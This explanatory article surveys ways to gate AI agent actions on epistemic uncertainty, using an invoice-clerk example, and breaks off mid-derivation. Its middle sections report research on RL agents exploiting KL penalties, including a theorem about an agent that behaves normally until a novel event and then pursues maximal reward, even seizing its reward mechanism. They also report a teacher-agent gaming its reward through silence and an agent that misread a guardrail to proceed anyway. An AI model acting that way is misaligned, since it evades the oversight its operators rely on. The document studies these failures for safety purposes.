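# Gating an AI agent's actions on epistemic uncertainty instead of output probability

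## Two reasons why an agent can be unsure what a human would do

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails, editing files or approving payments. Developers often give an agent a gate, a rule that lets an action through or holds it back according to a score, so that the agent stops when it is unsure. The score usually comes from the probability that the model assigns to its own output, which mixes two kinds of uncertainty that statisticians have long distinguished. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even then, because the outcome itself varies. Gating on epistemic uncertainty stops the agent when it lacks knowledge but lets it continue when it is unsure only because people choose differently.

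Suppose a firm's agent handles supplier invoices using a model trained to imitate the firm's clerks. An invoice arrives without an order number. The agent must pay it or hold it, and the model gives each option 50%. The clerks may actually split evenly over such invoices. Or the firm may have a rule against paying invoices without an order number, and the model's training data included no example of it. The clerks are the *demonstrator*, the human or group of humans whose choices the model has learned to imitate. The *answer distribution* is the true proportions in which they pay and hold such invoices, which are 50/50 if they split evenly and 0/100 if they follow the rule.

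*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines the two kinds of uncertainty in a way that fits this case well, because it concerns predicting a particular person's answers. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that would disappear if we could see unlimited further answers from that person, and aleatoric uncertainty is whatever would remain, such as randomness in the person's own decisions. A few more invoices without order numbers would reveal the firm's rule, but if the clerks split, a thousand more would only confirm the 50%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same contrast with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of the coin toss, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty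 about the word.

They also concede that the distinction may not matter to an agent that is forced to decide. It matters once the agent can refuse or delay. A gate typically offers four responses: act, abstain (do nothing), ask a question, or escalate (pass the decision to a person or a stronger model). *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) treats abstention as the most basic response and well-chosen questions as the most advanced, with diagnosis of the source of the doubt in between. If the firm has a rule the agent doesn't know, one question to a supervisor reveals it and settles every later invoice of that kind. If the clerks are evenly split, the reply is only one more sample from that split, so asking takes someone's time without helping the agent with the next invoice. Either action would have matched what some clerks do.

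The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not firm. Suppose the clerks' decisions split according to something they can see and the agent can't, such as whether the goods have arrived. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an added feature can separate outcomes that looked random without it, so the agent could reduce the seemingly "irreducible" uncertainty by checking the warehouse records. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, go further and argue that the two-way division breaks down for agents that talk to users, since a follow-up question can clear up an ambiguous request. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, keep the division because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different action: a clarifying question for an ambiguous request, and a search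 or a handover for a missing fact. A gate therefore has to count uncertainty as reducible only if this particular agent can reduce it by looking something up or asking.

### Scores computed from the output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uncertainty scores that use only the output into token-level scores, scores based on similarity of meaning, and confidence that the model states in words.

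The simplest token-level score is the probability of the token that decides the matter, here "pay" or "hold". For a longer answer one multiplies the token probabilities together. The product shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers usually correct it for length. Entropy takes in the whole distribution instead of the top option:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

It is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 1 bit when two options have half each.

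Entropy over tokens treats "Pay it" and "Approve the payment" as different outputs, so it can be high when a model is only choosing between phrasings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that avoids this problem. The method samples several answers to the same question (ten in the main tests), groups answers that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the groups. If five replies mean "pay" and five mean "hold", the semantic entropy is 1 bit, however the replies are worded.

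Researchers mostly compare such scores using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2 generation, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. However, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear whether any advanced method robustly beats plain sequence entropy when it has no examples of the task.

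Stated confidence is cheaper still: the user asks the model how sure it is and reads off a number.

Each of these scores can be the same for the invoice whether the clerks are split or the firm has a rule. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no function of a single predicted distribution can distinguish the two cases.

### Splitting the entropy between hypotheses

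One way round this is to work with several hypotheses about the clerks instead of one. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis $\theta$ a weight, and the weights after seeing the data form the posterior. Each hypothesis makes its own prediction $p_\theta$, and the weighted average of these is the overall prediction $\bar p$. Its entropy then divides exactly in two:

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big] \;+\; I(y;\theta)$$

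The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is the variation expected among the clerks even if one knew which hypothesis was true. The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as this last term.

Suppose every hypothesis assigns a 50% probability to the clerks paying the invoice. The total entropy is 1 bit, the average entropy of the hypotheses is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0. Now suppose half the weight is on hypotheses that assign 99% and half on hypotheses that assign 1%. The average prediction is still 50%, so the total entropy is still 1 bit. But each hypothesis now has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Under each hypothesis the clerks follow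 a rule, but the hypotheses differ on which rule it is. A gate on total entropy treats the two cases alike, while a gate on mutual information stops the agent only when the hypotheses conflict.

Separating the two terms requires several hypotheses, but a deployed language model is one set of weights. Lin and colleagues point out that treating it as the only hypothesis sets the mutual information to zero, so all its ignorance is counted as variation in the world. Rival hypotheses have to be generated some other way, and the available ways are imperfect. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, one of them on image classifiers, in which estimates of the two theoretically separate terms measured nearly the same thing, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

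Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner left with exactly two hypotheses, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. Measured by mutual information, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. Other researchers count how many hypotheses remain plausible, and by that measure the same learner has almost no epistemic uncertainty, because it has ruled out all the others. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection. They argue that the relevant quantity is how far the entropy of the prediction would fall after unlimited further data. With limited data, mutual information is only an estimate of that fall, and it can be badly wrong.

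### Measuring the distance from the truth

The other definition in common use leaves the hypotheses aside and compares the model's prediction $p$ with the true answer distribution $p^*$. Tomov and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the truth and epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\,\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

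KL measures how much more surprised, on average, someone who believes the model will be by what the clerks do than someone who knows the true shares. It is zero when the prediction matches the truth, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something that does happen approaches zero. The entropy of the truth plus the KL is the total, called the cross-entropy. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses the same split for each token.

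The definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same agent. The table works through the invoice, with all amounts in bits.

| Chance of payment according to the hypotheses | What the clerks do | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Mutual information | KL from truth to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all say 50% | split evenly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| all say 50% | always hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| half say 99%, half say 1% | split evenly | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
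| half say 99%, half say 1% | always hold | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| all say 99% | always hold | 0.08 | 0 | 6.64 |

In the third row, the hypotheses disagree, but their average is exactly right. Tomov and colleagues give the extreme case, in which each model in an ensemble assigns all its probability to a different answer and the true distribution is uniform over those answers. Mutual information is then at its maximum, and KL is zero. In the second and last rows, the hypotheses agree with one another but are all wrong.

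*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) connects the definitions by expressing mutual information as the average KL divergence from each hypothesis to the averaged prediction. The hypotheses at 99% and 1% each have a divergence of 0.92 bits from the average of 50%, which is the figure in the table. Mutual information is therefore the error an agent should expect if the truth is among its hypotheses and its weights on them are sound. If the truth is not among them, mutual information has no fixed relation to the error.

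Computing KL divergence requires the true answer distribution, which nobody has when the agent must decide, so KL is useful for evaluating a method afterward but not for gating actions. An agent with several hypotheses can compute mutual information before it acts, so a gate can use that instead.

### Needless stops and missed stops

A gate on output probability fails in two ways. If the clerks split evenly and the gate requires 90% confidence, the agent halts at every invoice of this kind. More training doesn't help, because as the model gets better at predicting the clerks, its probability stays closer to 50%.

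Language models show the same pattern on ordinary questions. Tomov and colleagues contrast "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", which has one answer, with a question about medication for type 2 diabetes, which has several. When there is one right answer, KL reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A widely spread prediction must then be poor, whereas it may be exactly right for a question with several answers. In tests with the open model Gemma-3-12b, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct responses to questions with several valid answers got higher uncertainty scores, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong responses. To correct for this, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes first predicting whether the question is ambiguous, then adjusting the uncertainty score accordingly.

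Missed stops are the more dangerous error because the agent acts. The last row of the table shows this case, where the model is 99% sure of paying but the rule is to hold. Sampling more answers does not prevent such errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates that when a model gives the same wrong answer five times, its semantic entropy is zero, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for errors a model makes consistently. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

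A model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, took questions that a model reliably answered correctly and put them in a slightly different setting, for instance after an introduction in a child's voice. They set the confidence threshold to minimize the combined number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers given in the new setting were above the threshold. They tested open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but the larger of the two Gemma models they compared did no better than the smaller.

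*Why Don't You Know?* finds that, contrary to the usual view of ambiguity, a model often settles on one reading of a question that leaves something out and answers with apparent confidence. The uncertainty score is then low in cases where a clarifying question would have helped. For some models, stated confidence was a better indicator of the problem than token probabilities.

Stated confidence has its own problem, which is calibration. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated and used more of the scale. Reading every 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol as 82% would correct its calibration but would help a gate little, because almost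 all the answers would still share one score. Ranking right answers above wrong ones is a separate ability, which a frontier model can have to some extent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state its chance for each. On the 87 that survived an audit, the stated chances ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714.

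An agent's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even if they ignore everything specific to the individual case. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench* that a model which always reports the overall base rate is calibrated, but its KL error equals all the information the input carries about the outcome. If a firm uses strict rules to decide which invoices to pay, and pays exactly half of them, an agent that gives every invoice a 50% chance of being paid is perfectly calibrated without having learned any of the rules.

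## Proofs that an imitator can stay safe by asking when its hypotheses disagree

The idea of stopping a system when its hypotheses conflict predates agents built on language models. In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed it among eight open problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". The system should recognize when its training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person only then. In a parable they retell, an army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under clouds and asked about them.

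The closest thing to a solution in their survey is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, a 2008 framework. A KWIK learner keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise outputs a special symbol so that a person can answer. If the list contains both "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness", the two disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks, and the reply eliminates one of them. Under certain conditions, such a learner asks only a limited number of times and makes no critical errors. But one of the hypotheses has to be correct, and efficient algorithms existed only for simple cases, such as short lists of hypotheses or linear hypotheses with few dimensions.

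When people's choices vary, the learner has to weigh its hypotheses instead of eliminating them one by one. If the clerks pay 90% of the invoices that lack an order number and hold the rest, a single held invoice does not refute the hypothesis that they pay 90%.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this. Each of its hypotheses is a complete policy for the demonstrator: given everything that has happened so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible action. The imitator starts with a prior weight $w(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

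$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\;q_k=1}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $q_k=1$ means that the demonstrator chose $a_k$. The imitator therefore learns only from the demonstrator's choices.

Next it decides which policies to take seriously. It ranks them by weight and keeps the $n$th policy if

$$w(\pi_n) \;\ge\; \alpha\sum_{m\le n} w(\pi_m),$$

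that is, if the policy's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. These policies form the top set. The imitator then takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any policy in the top set gives it. Unless the policies agree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator:

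$$\theta \;=\; 1-\sum_a \min_{\pi\in\text{top set}}\pi(a \mid h_{<t})$$

Suppose the agent that handles invoices has three hypotheses with posterior weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The first stays, and so does the second, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The third drops out because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The table shows how the agent acts for different probabilities of payment under the two remaining hypotheses.

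| First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Agent pays | Agent holds | Agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent is as unsure as it could be about what the next clerk would do, but it never asks. It pays half the invoices and holds the other half, as the clerks do.

This rule is more cautious than a gate on mutual information, because a hypothesis in the top set counts fully, regardless of its weight. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the hypotheses in the first row have 95% and 5% of the weight, the mutual information is only 0.09 bits, but the agent still asks with probability 0.7.

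The parameter $\alpha$ determines how improbable a hypothesis must become before the agent ignores it, and 0.2 is far too high. Suppose the third hypothesis gives payment a probability of 0.5, the agent asks about two invoices, and the clerks hold both. The second hypothesis now has 86% of the weight and is the only one in the top set, so the agent stops asking. But if the first hypothesis were true, the clerks would still hold two invoices in a row 1% of the time. The agent would then keep holding most invoices of this kind and never discover its mistake, because it learns only from answers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. That weight has to be estimated, because nobody knows it in advance.

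### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the true policy is among the hypotheses. If its prior weight is $w^*$, the probability that it stays in the top set forever is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w^*}.$$

With a prior weight of one in a thousand and an $\alpha$ of one in 100,000, that is 99%. As long as the true policy is in the set, the minimum over the set cannot exceed the true probability. So the agent is never more likely than the clerks to take an action on its own. If they never pay such invoices, it never pays one without asking.

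An imitator that always asked would satisfy this trivially. A second theorem therefore limits the asking. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w^*}+12\Big).$$

Because the sum of the cubes is finite, the probability of asking must shrink toward zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and would never stop asking.

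The bound is useless as a practical limit. For the prior weight and $\alpha$ above and two possible actions, it comes to about $5\times10^{19}$, so the agent could ask at every step for its entire deployment without exceeding it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting the agent watch the demonstrator for a while first. If many wrong hypotheses make bad predictions during that time, the weight of the true one grows exponentially.

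In their toy example, the imitator asked far less than the bound allows. A travel agent picks restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the travel agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 possible policies. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. The imitator ran for 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs it asked 487 times on average, and no client ever left. The theorem's bound for this setup is about $2\times10^{50}$ if all the policies start with equal weight. The imitator also handled aleatoric uncertainty as intended. Once it had learned that a client wants, for example, vegetarian food on a third of nights, it chose vegetarian restaurants at random with that probability,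 without asking each time.

Other theorems concern the consequences of the imitator's actions. Earlier theory about imitation dealt with settings that restart, such as a driver getting a new car after every crash, but the pessimistic imitator cannot start over, just as a sales representative cannot reset a relationship with a client. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator always acted is also unlikely when the imitator acts. The guarantee is weak for extremely rare events, because squaring an event's probability under the demonstrator lowers the bound for the imitator only about eightfold. It also requires a condition they call fairness, which means that the environment and the demonstrator behave the same whether or not the imitator asked.

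### Why an ordinary imitator makes a weak leash

Developers of language models rarely deploy a pure imitator. They usually train a model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn reward more likely. Reward is only a rough measure of what they want, so they often add a penalty for straying from the original model, measured by the KL divergence from the trained agent to that model.

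*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over its hypotheses instead of taking the minimum. An agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people the imitator learned from. Suppose the clerks never pay an invoice twice, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1% because it hasn't learned to rule it out. If the trained agent pays 1% of invoices twice, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero. The divergence from the clerks to the imitator is also only about 0.015 bits. But the divergence from the agent to the clerks is infinite, because the agent does something they never do.

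Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this in a new situation. They model the ideal imitator with algorithmic information theory, in which every hypothesis is a computer program and each extra bit of program length halves its prior weight. For each program that describes the clerks, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, such as the first invoice in a foreign currency, and then pursues maximum reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the weight of the original. An agent that waits for the event and then switches to pursuing reward therefore accumulates at most 20 bits of KL divergence in total, however long it continues.

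More training data hardly helps. It only raises the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened, and this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Relying on the penalty is dangerous if the strategies that earn nearly maximal reward are harmful, for example because the agent takes control of the mechanism that delivers the reward.

Replacing the average with the pessimistic minimum solves this problem, provided the true policy is in the top set. The pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so the KL divergence from the agent to this imitator is at least as large as the divergence to the demonstrator. An agent that stays within its KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the demonstrator. Unlike an ordinary imitator, which forbids an action only when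 it is certain that people would never take it, the pessimistic imitator forbids any action that people might never take. That can leave the agent with no permitted action, so the designers must let it refuse to act and, ideally, ask for help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues concede that an agent confined to what people might do may achieve less than a superhuman system could.

They tested the first half of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The model played a student, and an agent based on the same model played a teacher. The agent earned reward when a sentiment classifier judged the student's replies positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

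With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student answered with silence. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. Further silence used little of it, because the base model assigned a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With 10 nats, the agent behaved similarly but less consistently. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

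The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can push a base model into simple behavior that people rarely show, with only a small KL divergence from the base model. It did not test one step of the theory, the claim that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they maximize reward. It also did not include a pessimistic imitator, because nobody knew how to build one for a language model.

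### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar cases

The pessimistic imitator needs a prior weight for every policy the demonstrator might follow. Plaut, Zhu and Russell sought guarantees without Bayesian inference in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, an agent faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole series without one. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. A good agent would bring its regret close to zero while asking about an ever smaller share of situations.

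Their first result is that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks about a vanishing share of situations has a regret that approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many sections and picks the safe action in each at random, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another. Suppose there are a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks only 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections and can only guess in those. Even if a wrong guess never carries more than a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent makes so many wrong guesses that its chance of surviving is less than 1 in 50,000.

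The impossibility holds even if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the possible loss proportional to the distance between them. The researchers call this assumption local generalization. The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable. The researchers' algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which keeps mistakes few, and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the mentor isn't known to have taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

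The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If $n$ numbers describe a situation and there are $T$ steps, regret shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent that takes a million steps asks about 10% of the time when $n$ is 1 and about 72% of the time when $n$ is 10. Language model inputs have thousands of dimensions. The gate also detects only unfamiliarity, which is one source of ignorance among several. The theorem assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, so it doesn't cover clerks who disagree about identical invoices.

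*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a later research agenda by Plaut, reports an extension to environments where actions have lasting consequences and the agent can never start over. The average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question both still approach zero as the number of steps grows. But the algorithm has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

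### Letting several models veto each other

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe an efficient relative of the minimum rule that works with existing models. It needs $k$ models that can produce outputs and compute the probability of any given output. The user chooses $s$, the number of models assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. In each round the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it, and accepts the output with probability

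$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If the algorithm accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, whatever the other models do.

With $s=1$ and a single round, the algorithm applies the pessimistic imitator's rule to a fixed list of models. If two models give payment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the algorithm pays with probability 0.2, holds with probability 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.7. More rounds reduce abstention but make the algorithm less safe. After ten rounds it abstains only 3% of the time, but it pays with probability 0.65, more than three times the second model's 0.2. If both models give a payment probability of 0.5, the algorithm never abstains, so, like the imitator, it doesn't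 stop merely because people's choices vary.

Its weakness is that the safe models must overlap, meaning they give similar probabilities to the same outputs. That is easy when the choice is between paying and holding. For long texts, even harmless models may have almost no overlap because they word things differently, so the algorithm will nearly always abstain. Semantic entropy groups answers to address this same difficulty with phrasing. Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap but mostly leave the problem open.

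A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never leaked it, and abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy case, because the other two sources were the same image model and overlapped completely.

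### A Bayesian predictor as a guardrail

A gate can also be a separate system that assesses another agent's actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own. It would form theories that explain its data, estimate how likely statements are to be true, and explicitly track its uncertainty. As a guardrail, it would compute the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability were too high.

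*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in more detail. The guardrail withholds the output if acting, compared with abstaining, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. For example, an action that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7. Because the predictor averages over its theories, a theory that predicts disaster but has little weight raises the estimate only slightly, so the rule does not gate on epistemic uncertainty as such.

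*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) offers a more cautious alternative that uses the same top set as the pessimistic imitator. It shows that the true theory stays in the set with high probability if $\alpha$ is small enough. When it does, the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is an upper limit on the true risk. Suppose a theory with two-thirds of the weight puts the risk of harm at 0.1% and a theory with the remaining third puts it at 5%. The average is 1.7%, but the cautious guardrail uses 5%.

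Unlike the theorems about imitators, the 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors systematically let harmful actions through. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that such errors would have to be coordinated across many questions, and that nothing in the training rewards this coordination. They explicitly exclude harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. A gate on epistemic uncertainty is meant to catch these failures, but the theorem doesn't show that the guardrail would do so. The design is also incomplete, because the argument depends on a step that separates facts from people's claims, and that step exists only as a list of requirements.

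*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) applies its theorems to the Scientist AI proposal and concludes that a Scientist AI screening prompts for a more powerful agent cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. The paper adds that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted agent.

Agents can also misread a guardrail's output. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that consulted a risk-prediction tool while handling an appeal over a video. The tool returned a risk of zero and advised the agent to generate a safer action. The agent took the zero as confirmation that it had met all the conditions and went ahead with its original plan, even though a low estimate of harm is not evidence that an agent has made the necessary checks.

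### Where the assumptions fail

The pessimistic imitator's guarantees depend on the true policy being among its hypotheses. If the hypotheses in the top set agree but are all wrong, the imitator acts without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They find it plausible that a close approximation would be enough for the imitator to avoid whatever disasters the best available hypothesis avoids, but they have not proved it. Work on KWIK learning gives a reason for caution. Taylor and colleagues cite a version that tolerates some missing hypotheses, but the number of questions it asks can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the hypotheses are linear.

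In principle, the list of hypotheses could include every program that runs within a given time, so it would probably contain something close to the truth. But nobody can search such a list. In 2024 Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described finding a tractable approximation as an open problem and called for a major industry effort to solve it. No tractable version for language models appears to have been published since. Consensus sampling is efficient because it uses only a few given models, but there is no claim that one of them matches the demonstrator.

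The obvious substitute is an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. Models trained on the same data can easily all miss the same hypothesis.

In an experiment that Plaut describes, a gate based on an ensemble did no better than asking at random. The agent was trained in the video game CoinRun to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The training data fit both goals equally well, so the agent had good reason to ask. A simple threshold on its highest output probability did better than the ensemble, though no method was more than moderately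 successful. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than such methods usually have to detect. Another possible explanation is that all the models in the ensemble had learned to run to the wall, and so did not disagree.

Finally, someone has to answer the agent's questions well, because all the guarantees about imitators and mentors are relative to the mentor. An agent that copies careless clerks will be about as careless as they are. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build a dangerous application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. The fairness condition is also easy to break in an office. A supervisor who rushes through fifty of the agent's questions at the end of the day may decide differently from a clerk who has the invoice on the desk, and the agent would then learn the wrong policy.

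If nobody is available to ask, the agent can only act or abstain. Plaut reports a 2026 result for such an agent, which starts with a policy that works in familiar situations and a fallback that is always safe but achieves nothing. It tries its policy in slightly unfamiliar situations, where mistakes do little harm, and gradually learns how far it can go. Its average regret per step tends to zero, but only if rewards change smoothly between situations and the situations arrive independently. Fraudsters who notice which invoices the agent pays and send more like them would violate the second condition.

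## What one human answer per situation can teach a model, and what two can

Records of human behavior usually contain one choice per situation. For example, one clerk decided each invoice, and nobody knows what a colleague would have done. A language model trained on such records produces a single prediction. Nobody can yet build the pessimistic imitator's list of hypotheses for such a model, so a gate has to use that prediction or those of a few rival models. How well this works depends on whether the situation has only one right answer.

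### When only one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues prove that in this case the entropy of a prediction is a useful sign of ignorance. The KL error is then just the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, and a prediction with high entropy can't give any answer a high probability. If $\alpha_\delta$ is the highest probability any option can have when the entropy is at least $\delta$, then

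$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;-\log_2\alpha_\delta.$$

With two options, an entropy of at least 0.72 bits means neither option has a probability above 80%, so the error is at least 0.32 bits whichever option is right.

Low entropy gives a weaker assurance, because a model can be confident and wrong. But confident mistakes are costly. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% has an error of 6.64 bits, so a model with a low average error can't make many such mistakes. Let $\gamma_\delta$ be the lowest probability the top option can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$, and let $\bar L$ be the model's average error over all questions. Then

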